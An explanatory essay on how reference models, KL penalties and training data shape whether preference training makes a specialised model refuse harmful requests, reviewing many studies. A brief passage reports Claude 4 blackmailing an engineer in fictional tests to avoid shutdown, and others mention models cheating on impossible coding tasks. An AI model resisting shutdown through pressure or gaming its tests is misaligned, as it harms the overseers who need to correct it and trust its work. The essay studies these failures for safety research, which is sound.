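The amount of data XPO needs depends on how well the best possible mixture of training answers could cover good answers, not on how well the reference covers them. If there are only two answers, an even mixture covers every policy to within a factor of 2, even if the reference gives one of the answers once in a million attempts. For linear-softmax policies, the number of scored answers needed grows with the square of the number of features and the inverse square of the permitted error. In a preliminary experiment by Xie and colleagues, XPO matched other versions of DPO with much less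 preference data. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, also avoid strong coverage assumptions with an algorithm that favours uncertain answers. The total reward it loses while learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The saving is only in the number of scored answers. XPO's bonus makes its loss non-convex, so gradient descent may get stuck, and Foster and colleagues know of no efficient method guaranteed to minimise it. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, is closer to a practical compromise. It samples many answers from the reference but uses scores only for pairs that differ enough from those already scored. This keeps the number of scores moderate, but the number of samples still grows with C.

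Human judgements cost much more than model samples, so a developer could generate thousands of answers to the password request, use a classifier to pick out likely refusals and send only those to a judge. For 10,000 such prompts at p = 0.001, finding one safe answer each would take about 10 million samples, or 3 billion tokens at 300 tokens per answer. A large developer could afford that. At p = 0.000001, it would take 3 trillion tokens, and paying people to write the refusals would make more sense.

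### Experiments with a narrowed reference

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, directly test whether a narrower reference model worsens preference training. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model tends to lose the larger one's rarer behaviours. Developers often distil first and then run preference training on the small model. Cha and Cho compare this order with the reverse.

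The first experiment replaces text with points on a plane. The true distribution has eight Gaussian clusters, one of which is the target. A broad reference model has six clusters fitted to samples from the true distribution, and a narrow reference, distilled from the broad one, has three or four. The reward is highest at the centre of the target cluster and falls smoothly with distance. Before preference training, the broad reference produced more than twice as many points in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster reference.

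Cha and Cho ran each order with 20 random seeds under PPO, GRPO and DPO, varying β and the length of training. Preference training on the broad reference gave higher rewards and put more probability near the target in nearly all settings. Longer training didn't help the narrow reference under PPO, where its reward soon levelled off. With PPO, GRPO and on-policy DPO, the results from the narrow reference also varied much more between seeds.

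The second experiment used SmolLM2, a family of small language models. Cha and Cho trained a 360-million-parameter model on text sampled from the 1.7-billion-parameter version, then distilled it into a narrower model with 135 million parameters. These two models served as the references. Every sample began with the single word "The". A third model, also with 135 million parameters, was the judge and gave higher rewards to text it assigned a higher probability.

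Whether preference training came before or after distillation, the final model had 135 million parameters, and the results were averages over three seeds. With PPO, preference training first gave higher reward, better agreement with the judge and broader coverage of the original distribution. With DPO, it also gave higher reward and better agreement, but distilling first gave slightly broader coverage.

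Cha and Cho attribute the failures to two traps. In the "sampling trap", the narrow reference model rarely produces the desired behaviour, so little of it enters the training data. In the "learning trap", the KL penalty or DPO's reference term blocks the behaviour even when it appears in the data.

The sampling trap is more convincing than the learning trap. Cha and Cho derive the learning trap from a KL penalty that becomes infinite in PPO and a gradient that nearly vanishes in DPO. Neither happens at the start of training, when the policy is still a copy of the reference. The reference can therefore slow or limit learning, but it doesn't prevent learning from starting.

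The language experiment is also weaker evidence about rare behaviour than the Gaussian one. Cha and Cho made the judge by distilling the broad reference at a low sampling temperature, which favours text to which that reference already assigns high probability, so the target had no equivalent of a refusal that the model gives once in a thousand attempts. The two orders also applied preference training to models of different sizes, one almost three times as large as the other, so greater capacity could explain part of the gap.

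The sampling problem also applies to mid-training, because the number of samples needed to get a safe answer depends on its probability p, whatever lowered p. The loss of capacity doesn't apply, since mid-training normally leaves the model the same size. The recommended order is harder to transfer. Its equivalent would be safety training before specialist training, and studies of that order have often found that the later training on narrow text makes the model less safe.

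### Safe answers from people or other models

The main reply to the sampling argument is that the specialised model doesn't have to write the safe answers. A person can write a refusal to the password request in a few minutes, and a general-purpose model can write thousands. Such data are off-policy, meaning they come from outside the model being trained. The lower bound on computation doesn't apply to them, because it covers only algorithms that get answers by sampling the model. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) likewise places the bound among results that assume fixed, sampling-style access.

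*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a simplified language model with one correct answer per prompt. It shows that the number of scored answers needed for training grows with the inverse of the probability that the policy generating them gives the correct one. That policy can be different from the one being trained. If an outside model answers the password request safely half the time, the inverse probability falls from 1,000 to 2, even though the specialised model's p is still 0.001.

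Using the outside answers for SFT also reduces how much rarity slows learning. In the same one-score model, the gradient from a safe demonstration is 1 − p, which is largest when safe answers are rare. At an equal learning rate and with a reward gap of 1, policy-gradient training needs about 128 times as many updates as SFT to raise p from 0.001 to 0.5. The number of SFT updates grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the starting value.

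SFT only has to make safe answers common enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce them. If demonstrations raise the probability of a safe answer, p, from 0.001 to 0.05, the share of GRPO groups of 16 with at least one safe answer rises from 1.6% to 56%. In the film-quotation experiment, fine-tuning took Qwen3-1.7B to only 14%, but reinforcement learning then took it to 98.7%. Without the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning reached 10%. However, the quotation was a single fixed string, whereas a model has to learn to refuse in many wordings and situations.

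Many developers already include refusals in their SFT data. Rare sampling of safe answers is therefore most likely to be a problem when both the specialist text and the later instruction data contain almost no safety examples.

A DPO preference pair can combine a refusal from another source with a script from the specialised model. Every pair built this way contrasts a refusal with a script, whereas only 0.2% of sampled pairs would. Similar pairs can teach a reward model to score refusals above scripts. But a better reward model doesn't make the policy write refusals, so PPO and GRPO still couldn't reinforce one until the policy sampled it.

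Outside answers added directly to PPO or GRPO can have almost no effect. These methods usually weight an answer by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. This ratio can be close to zero for a refusal that the specialised model almost never generates. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave out the ratio in their main analysis and still obtain a nearly optimal rate. A developer can also avoid the problem by using the refusals for SFT first.

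Off-policy data have other limits that more copies won't fix:

- They can't show whether DPO has moved probability to scripts outside the preference pairs. Detecting that takes fresh samples from the trained model.
- They pass on the habits of whoever wrote them. If most demonstrations are curt refusals, SFT will tend to make curt refusals common, and a reward that scores all refusals equally won't correct this.
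- They don't change the reward gap that the odds rule requires if developers keep the specialised model as the reference. If developers apply SFT first and then freeze the result as π_ref, the demonstrations raise p for both sampling and the penalty.

A demonstration also belongs to a particular prompt, and how far its effect reaches prompts absent from training is a separate question.

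## Whether the skew travels through the penalty or through the starting weights

Standard preference training uses the SFT checkpoint both as the reference from which the KL penalty measures drift and as the starting weights. When a trained model is as unsafe as its reference, that result alone doesn't show whether the penalty or the starting weights were responsible.

The closed-form argument concerns only the anchor, because the formula for the optimum does not include the starting weights. A developer who kept the specialised model as the anchor but started training from a different model would have the same optimum.

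### What each role predicts without a penalty

Setting β = 0 removes the KL penalty, so the best policy is any that gives only the highest-reward answers. If the skew came only from the penalty, training without it would eventually make the model refuse the password request every time, even if refusals earned only slightly more reward. If the skew also comes from the starting weights, it can persist without the penalty, because training starts from a policy that almost never refuses and changes it gradually.

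A starting point can even imitate an anchor. Suppose each answer's log-probability grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the policy's current average reward, as happens under an idealised method called natural policy gradient. After training for a time t with no penalty, the policy is

π_t(y) = π_0(y) · exp(t · r(y)) / Z_t

where π_0 is the starting policy. This is the KL-regularised optimum with π_0 as the reference and 1/t in place of β. For the specialised model, with p = 0.001 and a reward gap of 0.46, stopping at t = 10 gives a safe rate of 9%, the same as the optimum at β = 0.1. The difference is that the safe rate keeps rising if unpenalised training continues, whereas a penalised run settles at 9%.

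The ordinary policy gradient behind PPO and GRPO can make a skew worse. In a model with one adjustable score per kind of answer, each score changes at a rate of π(y) times the difference between the answer's reward and the average reward, so a common answer gains faster than a rare one with the same reward. Suppose the specialised model gives nine curt refusals for every helpful one, and every refusal earns a reward of 1 and every script 0. By the time unpenalised training has raised the safe rate to 99%, curt refusals outnumber helpful ones by about 2,500 to one. (This ratio can be calculated because e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂) stays constant during training, where s₁ and s₂ are the scores of two equally rewarded kinds.) The KL-regularised optimum would have kept the ratio at nine to one, so in this case the skew grows because of the starting weights, and the KL penalty would limit it.

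*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same effect in a small GRPO simulation with three equally correct tokens. The more uneven the starting probabilities, the faster and more predictably the policy collapsed onto one token, while the total share of correct answers stayed high. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise finds that the variety of answers keeps declining without a KL penalty. Its analysis suggests that the penalty preserves variety when the base model is capable but can hinder learning when the base model is weak. If a model is good at coding but bad at refusing, a single penalty could therefore preserve variety on coding prompts while hindering learning on prompts it should refuse.

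### On-policy training stays near its start

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the best-known evidence that a model can stay near its starting point during training without a KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using GRPO with the KL coefficient set to zero. Its scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. SFT reached similar performance on the new tasks but substantially reduced performance on the old ones.

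To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science task. One trained only on the model's own correct answers, with no negative examples, and it preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. Another used negative examples but took all its answers from outside the model, and it forgot about as much as SFT. On-policy data therefore seem to matter more than negative examples.

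Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under two conditions, policy-gradient training with rewards of 0 or 1 and no penalty converges to the policy closest to the starting policy in KL divergence among all those that always earn the reward. The available policies must form an exponential family, and training must solve each step almost exactly. They acknowledge that a neural network may not satisfy the first condition. Small gradient steps can violate the second, which is how the refusals in the calculation above went from a ratio of 9:1 to 2,500:1.

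The theorem implies that training would move the specialised model to the nearest policy that always answers the password request safely, even though that policy is 6.9 nats away, provided that training sampled enough refusals to learn from. It predicts that the mix of refusals will stay as it was at the start, even without a KL penalty, but not that a skewed start will keep a model unsafe when the reward favours safety.

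In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the KL penalty's effect directly by training Llama and Qwen instruction models with GRPO, once with β = 0.05 and once with no penalty, on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. The trade-off between gaining the new skill and losing old ones was similar with and without the penalty, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. Their tests of old skills included two safety datasets. When Llama-3.1-8B learned the general-knowledge task, its average score on the other tasks rose by 0.2 points with GRPO and fell by 38.5 with SFT on answers from a larger model.

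That average mixes safety with mathematics and other skills, so it doesn't give the change in safety alone. Chen and colleagues also dispute part of Shenfeld and colleagues' account. They agree that on-policy data reduce forgetting, but find that the KL divergence from the starting model does not always predict how much a model forgets.

Both studies started from models that already followed instructions well and rewarded them for something other than safety. They show that starting weights can preserve existing behaviour without an anchor to the reference model. Neither study tested whether the weights would preserve an unsafe habit that the reward opposes.

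### When the penalty in the code is a different penalty

Comparing runs with and without a penalty assumes that the code implements the penalty as the formula defines it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that it often doesn't, because a sample-based estimate of the KL divergence can have the right average value but the wrong gradient.

The simplest estimator, K1, is the logarithm of π/π_ref for a sampled answer. Subtracting it from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Some code adds it to the loss instead and differentiates it directly, and then the average gradient is

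Σ_y π(y) · ∇ ln π(y) = ∇ Σ_y π(y) = 0

The reference probability doesn't appear in the gradient because it doesn't depend on the weights being trained. In such a run, the KL term doesn't keep the policy close to the reference at any value of β, even though a KL penalty would appear in the logs. The term still adds noise, and several of Shah and colleagues' runs with it became unstable.

Popular GRPO implementations add a different estimator, K3, to the loss. For each token it is ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. Shah and colleagues show that its gradient is that of the forward KL divergence at each token, so these runs don't optimise the objective that the closed form solves.

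The change matters when safe answers are rare. If the first token settles whether the model refuses, the earlier forward-KL calculation applies. The specialised model then needs a smaller reward gap than under the standard penalty to be safe half the time, but a far larger one to be safe 99% of the time. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the sizes of these gaps don't carry over directly to a real run, though the direction of each difference probably does. This suggests that a GRPO model could become safer quite easily but still give some unsafe answers that are hard to train away.

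In Shah and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, subtracting K1 from the reward worked best. With Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, it beat the usual GRPO arrangement by average relative margins of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science. Subtracting K3 from the reward made training partly or completely collapse at every β they tried.

### Recipes with no anchor

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the recipes that omit the KL penalty and still perform well. Light-R1 and Logic-RL keep the penalty and also report large improvements. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it for stability and variety, because its starting checkpoint can already reason coherently. In asynchronous training, where the answers come from slightly outdated versions of the policy, Shah and colleagues found that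 a suitable penalty stabilised runs that were unstable without one.

An ablation in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that the KL penalty can limit a policy's improvement. The developers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001, using the original model as the reference. They then continued from the resulting checkpoint in two runs, one with the same penalty towards the original model and one with no penalty. In the penalised run, the KL divergence fell rapidly towards zero, and the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, stopped improving much. Both runs had the same starting weights, so the penalty accounts for the difference.

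One likely reason the penalty can do this even with a coefficient as small as 0.001 is that when all the answers in a GRPO group score the same, the penalty provides the only gradient for that prompt. A specialised model's answers to the password request would usually all score the same. If a few groups raised the refusal rate slightly by chance, the penalty could undo part of that gain in later groups.

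Setting β = 0 would remove the penalty's pull toward the reference model, but training would still start from the skewed weights, so the policy would rarely sample the responses that the reference model seldom produces.

### Six checkpoints that looked alike

The closest experiment to the mid-training question is *Similar Models Learn Differently*, in which Lu and colleagues varied only the last text a model saw before SFT. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining and made six branches. Each branch trained on another 500 million tokens of a single type:

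- ordinary web text
- web text selected with a different filter
- discussions of values and of how AI models should behave
- safety text, consisting of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text

Every branch then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs with β = 0.1. Lu and colleagues measured refusal on three collections of harmful requests. After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of them and the safety branch 88.2%, and no branch differed significantly from the safety branch. The branches also scored similarly on instruction following and general ability.

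DPO then lowered refusal in every case, but by different amounts. Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison between web and safety text using other preference data, GRPO on two arithmetic tasks, and a second model family. The table gives the average fall in refusal, in percentage points.

| Training after SFT | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 |
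| DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena users | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| GRPO on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| GRPO on a number puzzle | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback, with Pythia-1B | 25.3 | 10.5 |

The two branches learned the arithmetic equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% on greatest common divisors, so the safety branch didn't keep its refusals by learning less. DPO also changed the two branches' weights by almost exactly the same amount in the one pair of runs that Lu and colleagues checked.

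Two further branches were trained on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusal less in the branch trained on the safety text last, by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on the three collections, compared with 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points in the branch trained on it first.

The effect faded as the final window became a smaller share of training. At the 49-billion-token checkpoint, where the window added about 1% to the tokens already seen, safety text preserved 9.1 points more refusal than web text. The difference fell to 3.0 points at 504 billion tokens and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. Real mid-training could still be large enough to matter, since Olmo 3's 100 billion mid-training tokens are about 1.7% of its pretraining and the K2-Horizon flagship's share is close to 13%. But the relationship was measured on a 1-billion-parameter model and may not hold at their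 scale.

Safety text had costs too. The safety branch of OLMo refused more harmless and borderline requests, and it scored 0.9 points lower on average on four tests of general ability. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. The text seems to have preserved a general habit of refusing more than an ability to tell dangerous requests from innocent ones. (The extra refusals of harmless requests did not appear in Pythia.)

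The mathematics branch is the most relevant to the argument about specialist text. It gained no protection relative to web text, and after DPO it refused significantly less than the safety branch. Lu and colleagues describe both mathematics and the second web corpus as unprotective, and don't identify any special harm from mathematics. The experiment therefore supports adding safety text late more than it supports the fear that narrow text makes a model unsafe.

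### Weights or unmeasured answers

Each branch's own SFT checkpoint was both its anchor and its starting point, so the experiment can't fully separate the two. The arithmetic results are still evidence against the anchor as the cause. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference only on the training prompts, which in those runs were all arithmetic problems. The objective therefore didn't depend on whether the model kept refusing harmful requests, and the closed form doesn't predict whether it would. The refusals disappeared because the network uses the same weights for arithmetic and for everything else, and with the web branch's starting weights, arithmetic training evidently changed other behaviour more.

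Part of the effect has a simpler explanation. Lu and colleagues took one greedy answer per prompt, so branches with different probabilities of refusing could look identical. Suppose the web branch refused a request with probability 0.6 after SFT and the safety branch with probability 0.9. If DPO then lowered the log-odds of refusing by 1 in each branch, the probabilities would fall to 0.36 and 0.77, and only the web branch would appear to have lost its refusal.

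On this account, the checkpoints already had different distributions, and sampling many answers from each before DPO would have shown it. If their full distributions on harmful requests also matched, the cause would have to be some other property of the weights, such as how easily a change learned on one kind of prompt spreads to another. Then even a perfect measurement of p on the reference model wouldn't predict how the model will respond to training.

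The experiment also measured the loss of refusals that SFT had taught. Neither the DPO data nor the arithmetic rewards targeted safety. Developers of an over-specialised model instead want to add refusals that are rare or missing. The results don't show whether weights that lose refusals slowly also learn them quickly.

### DPO with an outside reference

In DPO, a developer can separate the anchor from the starting point by computing the reference probabilities with a different model. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024), an early study, tested this with two starting models, one built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tülu 2, on Llama 2. Each was trained with either itself or one of two stronger models as the reference. The table shows the best score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, over several values of β.

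| Starting model | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The reference clearly mattered, since changing it moved the Mistral model's score by almost five points. The starting model mattered too. With the stronger Mistral model as the reference and β = 1, the two starting models scored 20.25 and 7.85. If both runs had reached DPO's ideal solution, they would have produced the same policy, because that solution depends only on the reference, β and the preferences.

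Part of that gap may reflect differences in ability between the two model families, since a policy can't match a target its network can't represent. Liu and colleagues suggest that a strong reference helps only if it resembles the model in training, which fits the finding that each starting model did best with a reference from its own family. With only two starting models, that finding is weak evidence at most.

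With the reference removed from the loss, the objective corresponds to maximising reward plus an entropy bonus, so no skew from a reference remains in its optimum. The Mistral model trained this way ranked 69.7% of preference pairs correctly, compared with 60.5% for standard DPO. It was a worse assistant, however, scoring 12.84 against 16.25, and its answers were about twice as long.

An outside reference also changes DPO's first step. Suppose a specialised reference has a margin of −20 on a pair while the general starting model has a margin of 0. At β = 0.1, the pair's gradient weight starts at 0.12 instead of the usual 0.5, so the pair contributes little to the first updates. If the models swap roles, the weight starts at 0.88. The "learning trap" that Cha and Cho describe, in which the reference leaves a pair with almost no gradient, can therefore be present at the start of training, but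 only when the reference and the starting model differ.

### An experiment that would separate the two roles

Cha and Cho ask which model should serve as the reference, but their two training orders change the anchor and the starting weights together. Separating the two effects requires four runs, with a general and a specialised model each used as the starting point and as the anchor in every combination. For the password request, with β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.46, the two simplest hypotheses predict the following.

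| Starting weights | Anchor | Safe rate if only the anchor matters | Safe rate if only the starting weights matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | General | 99% | High |
| General | Specialised | 9% | High |
| Specialised | General | 99% | Low |
| Specialised | Specialised | 9% | Low |

Only the middle rows can distinguish the two hypotheses, because the first and last rows are ordinary preference training, for which both hypotheses predict the same ordering. A mixed result is likely, and the size of each effect would then show whether a developer should spend money on the penalty or the starting weights.

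The general model should be the specialised model's control, trained on general text, and both should receive the same SFT. This would avoid the mismatch between model families in the 2024 study. Two more runs with β = 0, one from each model, would show the effect of the starting weights without the penalty. The penalty should use K1 in the reward, because K1 in the loss would have no effect and could lead us to wrongly attribute the skew to the starting weights.

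The experiment should also vary training time. The reference model in the KL penalty changes the optimal policy, so its effect should persist in longer runs. If the starting weights only slow learning, their effect should shrink as training continues. If it doesn't, either the policy is still failing to sample safe answers or the weights are stuck for a reason the simple theory leaves out. Repeating the experiment after giving both models the same small set of written refusals would help distinguish these two explanations.

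The crossed runs also start away from their anchor. On the password request, a policy that starts from the general model is 2.76 nats from the specialised anchor, while one that starts from the specialised model is 0.69 nats from the general anchor. The penalty therefore acts from the first update, pushing the first policy towards scripts and the second towards refusals. With a general anchor and no difference in reward, the optimal policy would still be safe half the time, but the specialised model would have to sample some refusals before the penalty could move it in that direction.

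No published study appears to have run the full design with safety as the outcome. The Skywork ablation varied the anchor from a single starting point and measured performance in mathematics. Liu and colleagues varied both, but used unrelated model families and tested general helpfulness. Together, these studies give good reason to think that both the anchor and the starting point matter, but neither estimates how much of an unsafe skew comes through each.

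## How widely new training data corrects an earlier skew

Every demonstration and preference pair belongs to a particular prompt, and so does every term in the RLHF objective. Write D(x) for the share of training prompts that are x. Written out over all prompts, the objective is

Σ_x D(x) · [ E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ]

where the expectation runs over the policy's answers to x. If a prompt never appears in training, D(x) is zero and its whole term disappears. The reward doesn't push the model towards a safe answer to that prompt, and the penalty doesn't hold it to the reference's answer. DPO's loss is an average over preference pairs, so it has the same gap.

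The formula for the optimum therefore does not determine behaviour on uncovered prompts. If a model stored a separate distribution for every prompt, training would not change its answers to uncovered prompts. A real network shares its weights across prompts, so training on some of them changes its answers to others. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, for example, training on arithmetic made models refuse fewer harmful requests. The coefficient β affects answers to uncovered prompts only indirectly. It holds the policy close to the reference on training prompts, which probably also limits how far the weights move.

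### Number of examples and breadth of prompts

Suppose the specialised coding model answers safely 0.1% of the time when asked for help with stealing passwords, writing phishing emails or secretly tracking a partner's phone. The developers write 1,000 training examples for each of the first two fields, and the safe rate there rises to 98%. Doubling the examples in both fields raises it to 99%. If nothing carries over between fields, the safe rate on phone tracking stays at 0.1%, so the doubling lifts the average over the three fields only from 65.4% to 66.0%. If the developers had instead written 1,000 examples about phone tracking, the average would be 98%, with half as many extra examples.

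Some of the correction usually carries over to requests the new data doesn't cover, but a deeply skewed model needs more of it to carry over. Raising the specialised model's safe rate from 0.1% to 99% shifts the log-odds of a safe answer by 11.5. If half of that shift reached the uncovered phone-tracking requests, the safe rate there would be only 24%. Reaching even 50% would take 60% of the shift. A general model that starts at 50% needs a shift of only 4.6 to reach 99%, and half of that would raise its safe rate on phone tracking to 91%.

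*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) proposes a finer measure of breadth than the number of fields a dataset covers. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into separate features, to find the features that distinguish safety data from other data. It then measures a dataset's diversity by how many of these features a fixed number of examples covers. The selection method favours prompts that add the most new features per word. For example, one long prompt scores badly because most of it is background and its safety features all centre on one concept.

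Training data can vary in its answers without covering a wider range of prompts. *More is Less* (2025) kept the same 10,000 safety prompts and changed which models wrote the answers used for DPO. Mixing sources weakened the safety training, and using a stronger model's answers as the preferred ones gave the worst results. *More is Less* concludes that models learn safety best from their own outputs. An over-specialised model would struggle to learn this way, since it rarely writes safe answers.

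### 164 examples against 190 million tokens

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the effects of mid-training withstand later examples. In its invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can either choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which has rules about qualifications and taking turns but doesn't mention cost.

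GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, was mid-trained on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks with one of these motives. A control model was trained on unrelated text. Each model then went through general instruction tuning and a final round of SFT on 8,192 example assignments.

In the basic version, the charter and the price favoured the same crew in every example, so the examples taught the task without showing which motive to follow. In other versions, the two motives conflicted in 164 of the examples (2%) or in all of them, and those examples showed which motive the clerk followed. The table gives the share of new conflicts in which each model chose the charter's crew.

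| Mid-training text | Ambiguous examples only | 164 examples favour profit | 164 examples favour the charter | All examples favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% | 98% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 5% | 77% | 98% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% | 92% |

When the examples were ambiguous, mid-training on the charter raised the rate of charter-following from 37% to 90%. Replacing 164 examples with ones that favoured profit cut the rate to 13%. More mid-training hardly helped, since the same replacement cut the rate from 89% to 17% even after a billion tokens of it.

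The bottom row is closer to the problem of an over-specialised model, because there the new examples have to correct a motive the model learned from the earlier text. For GLM-4.5-Air, 164 examples were less effective in this direction, raising charter-following from 5% to 38%, and the model still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. The same examples took the control to 77%, so the earlier text made correction harder. When all 8,192 examples favoured the charter, the difference from the control shrank to 6 points. Gemma 3 27B was easier to correct, and 164 examples raised its charter-following from 12% to 78%.

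The override is less strange than it looks, because the 164 examples, though only 2% of the data, were the only ones that could settle the choice between the two motives. The other 8,028 fitted either one. A safety dataset can be ambiguous in the same way. If every request the model learns to decline contains the word "steal", the data fit both a rule about harm and a rule about vocabulary, and the earlier training may determine which one the model learns. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values because their mid-training documents differed.

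The override used supervised fine-tuning with no KL penalty, so it can't show how many preference pairs a developer would need to overcome one. The task was also fictional, chosen so that the models would have few associations with it from pretraining, whereas a coding model has seen many scripts. Most conditions had only one training run.

### Rules that no example demonstrated

Seven of the charter's rules can decide between crews. In one experiment, Baines and colleagues used examples that all favoured the charter, but two of the seven rules never decided the outcome. The control model learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly. On assignments that depended on the other two, it chose the right crew 19% of the time, about what random choice among five crews would give. More examples of the five rules could hardly have helped, because the model already followed them.

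The model mid-trained on the charter had read about all seven rules, and it reached 53% on the two undemonstrated rules. For Gemma 3 27B, the control reached 26% and the model with charter mid-training reached 37%. Some of the benefit came from documents that contained worked examples of the two rules. When Baines and colleagues replaced those with general descriptions, the gain shrank in both models. In tests with a fictional version of Python, the models followed undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning on the other rules continued.

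Mid-training had less influence when reinforcement learning replaced the final round of SFT. Baines and colleagues ran GRPO on a version of Gemma 4 26B, using assignments that rewarded both motives equally. When the model answered without written reasoning, charter mid-training raised charter-following by only 8 points over the control, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. When it reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew. These runs show that a good influence from mid-training can have little effect after reinforcement learning. They don't test whether reinforcement learning could correct a bad influence, since no reward favoured the charter.

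The change in behaviour appeared only in the assignment task. In conversation, the charter-trained GLM model trained on 164 profit examples showed about as much knowledge of the rules as the one trained on none, and it said about as often that it would put rules before profit.

### From chat to tool use

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports a similar gap between conversation and action in Anthropic's models. The great majority of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat data that included no agentic tool use. That had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but it didn't carry over reliably to agentic tasks. In fictional tests that gave it tools and a goal, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

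Their explanation is that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training doesn't cover a situation. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in a test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude Why*, describes a scaled-down run of the company's post-training focused on alignment data. The misalignment rate on the agentic tests fell only slightly and levelled off early, as one would expect if the training lacked the right kind of prompt.

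Tool definitions, like the system prompt, are part of x, so p can differ for the same request with and without tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in five models in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote each harmful request in three matched versions, one as plain chat and two with tools, and checked the tool calls against a list of 20 forbidden actions. The models refused 44% to 76% of the requests in chat. Under ordinary prompting, 10% to 52% of the requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools.

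The lowest figure, for Command R 7B, makes the model look safer than it is, because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. A system prompt with explicit safety reminders narrowed the gap from 37% to 11% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. The results show that a developer can't infer p for agentic prompts from refusals in chat. They don't prove that a lack of agentic examples caused the gap, because Gupta and colleagues tested finished models and didn't vary their training data.

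Broadening the context can take little work. Kutasov and colleagues added varied system prompts and definitions of tools that were never needed to chat exercises built around harmful requests, leaving the users' messages unchanged. Mixing these exercises into reinforcement learning made scores on the agentic tests improve faster. The improvement was small, but none of the exercises required the model to act as an agent.

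### When narrow data generalise

Training on a single field can improve behaviour far outside it. The strongest evidence comes from an OpenAI study, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations about health and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. A baseline model received the same amount of training on standard data.

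Training on the health conversations improved scores on 17 of 19 evaluations, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. Jagadeesh and colleagues report gains on tests of deception and of cheating at coding tasks, neither of which involves health. On one test with impossible coding tasks, the score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40%.

The reward mattered as well as the prompts. In another run, Jagadeesh and colleagues used conversations from many fields but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following, and none of the ten evaluations improved significantly. When they rewarded the beneficial traits on the same conversations, seven did. A developer who adds prompts from a missing field but scores the answers with a reward model that favours working code could therefore see no improvement.

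The baseline was a capable general model that already scored 94% on one set of alignment questions. Strengthening habits that a model already has may generalise more easily than creating them in a model that almost never refuses requests. The same reservation applies to *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026). It ran DPO on three instruction-tuned models with data about cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity, and found that training on a single field also improved safety on general tests.

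*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) started from base models instead, which is closer to the case of a model with few safe behaviours. After SFT on cybercrime examples, the models' safety scores were only about 39% to 42% on requests about violence and physical harm, and hardly any better on cybercrime itself. The models had therefore learned little that could transfer, though Karouzos and colleagues take the low scores on violence as confirmation that refusals learned on cybercrime don't transfer to it.

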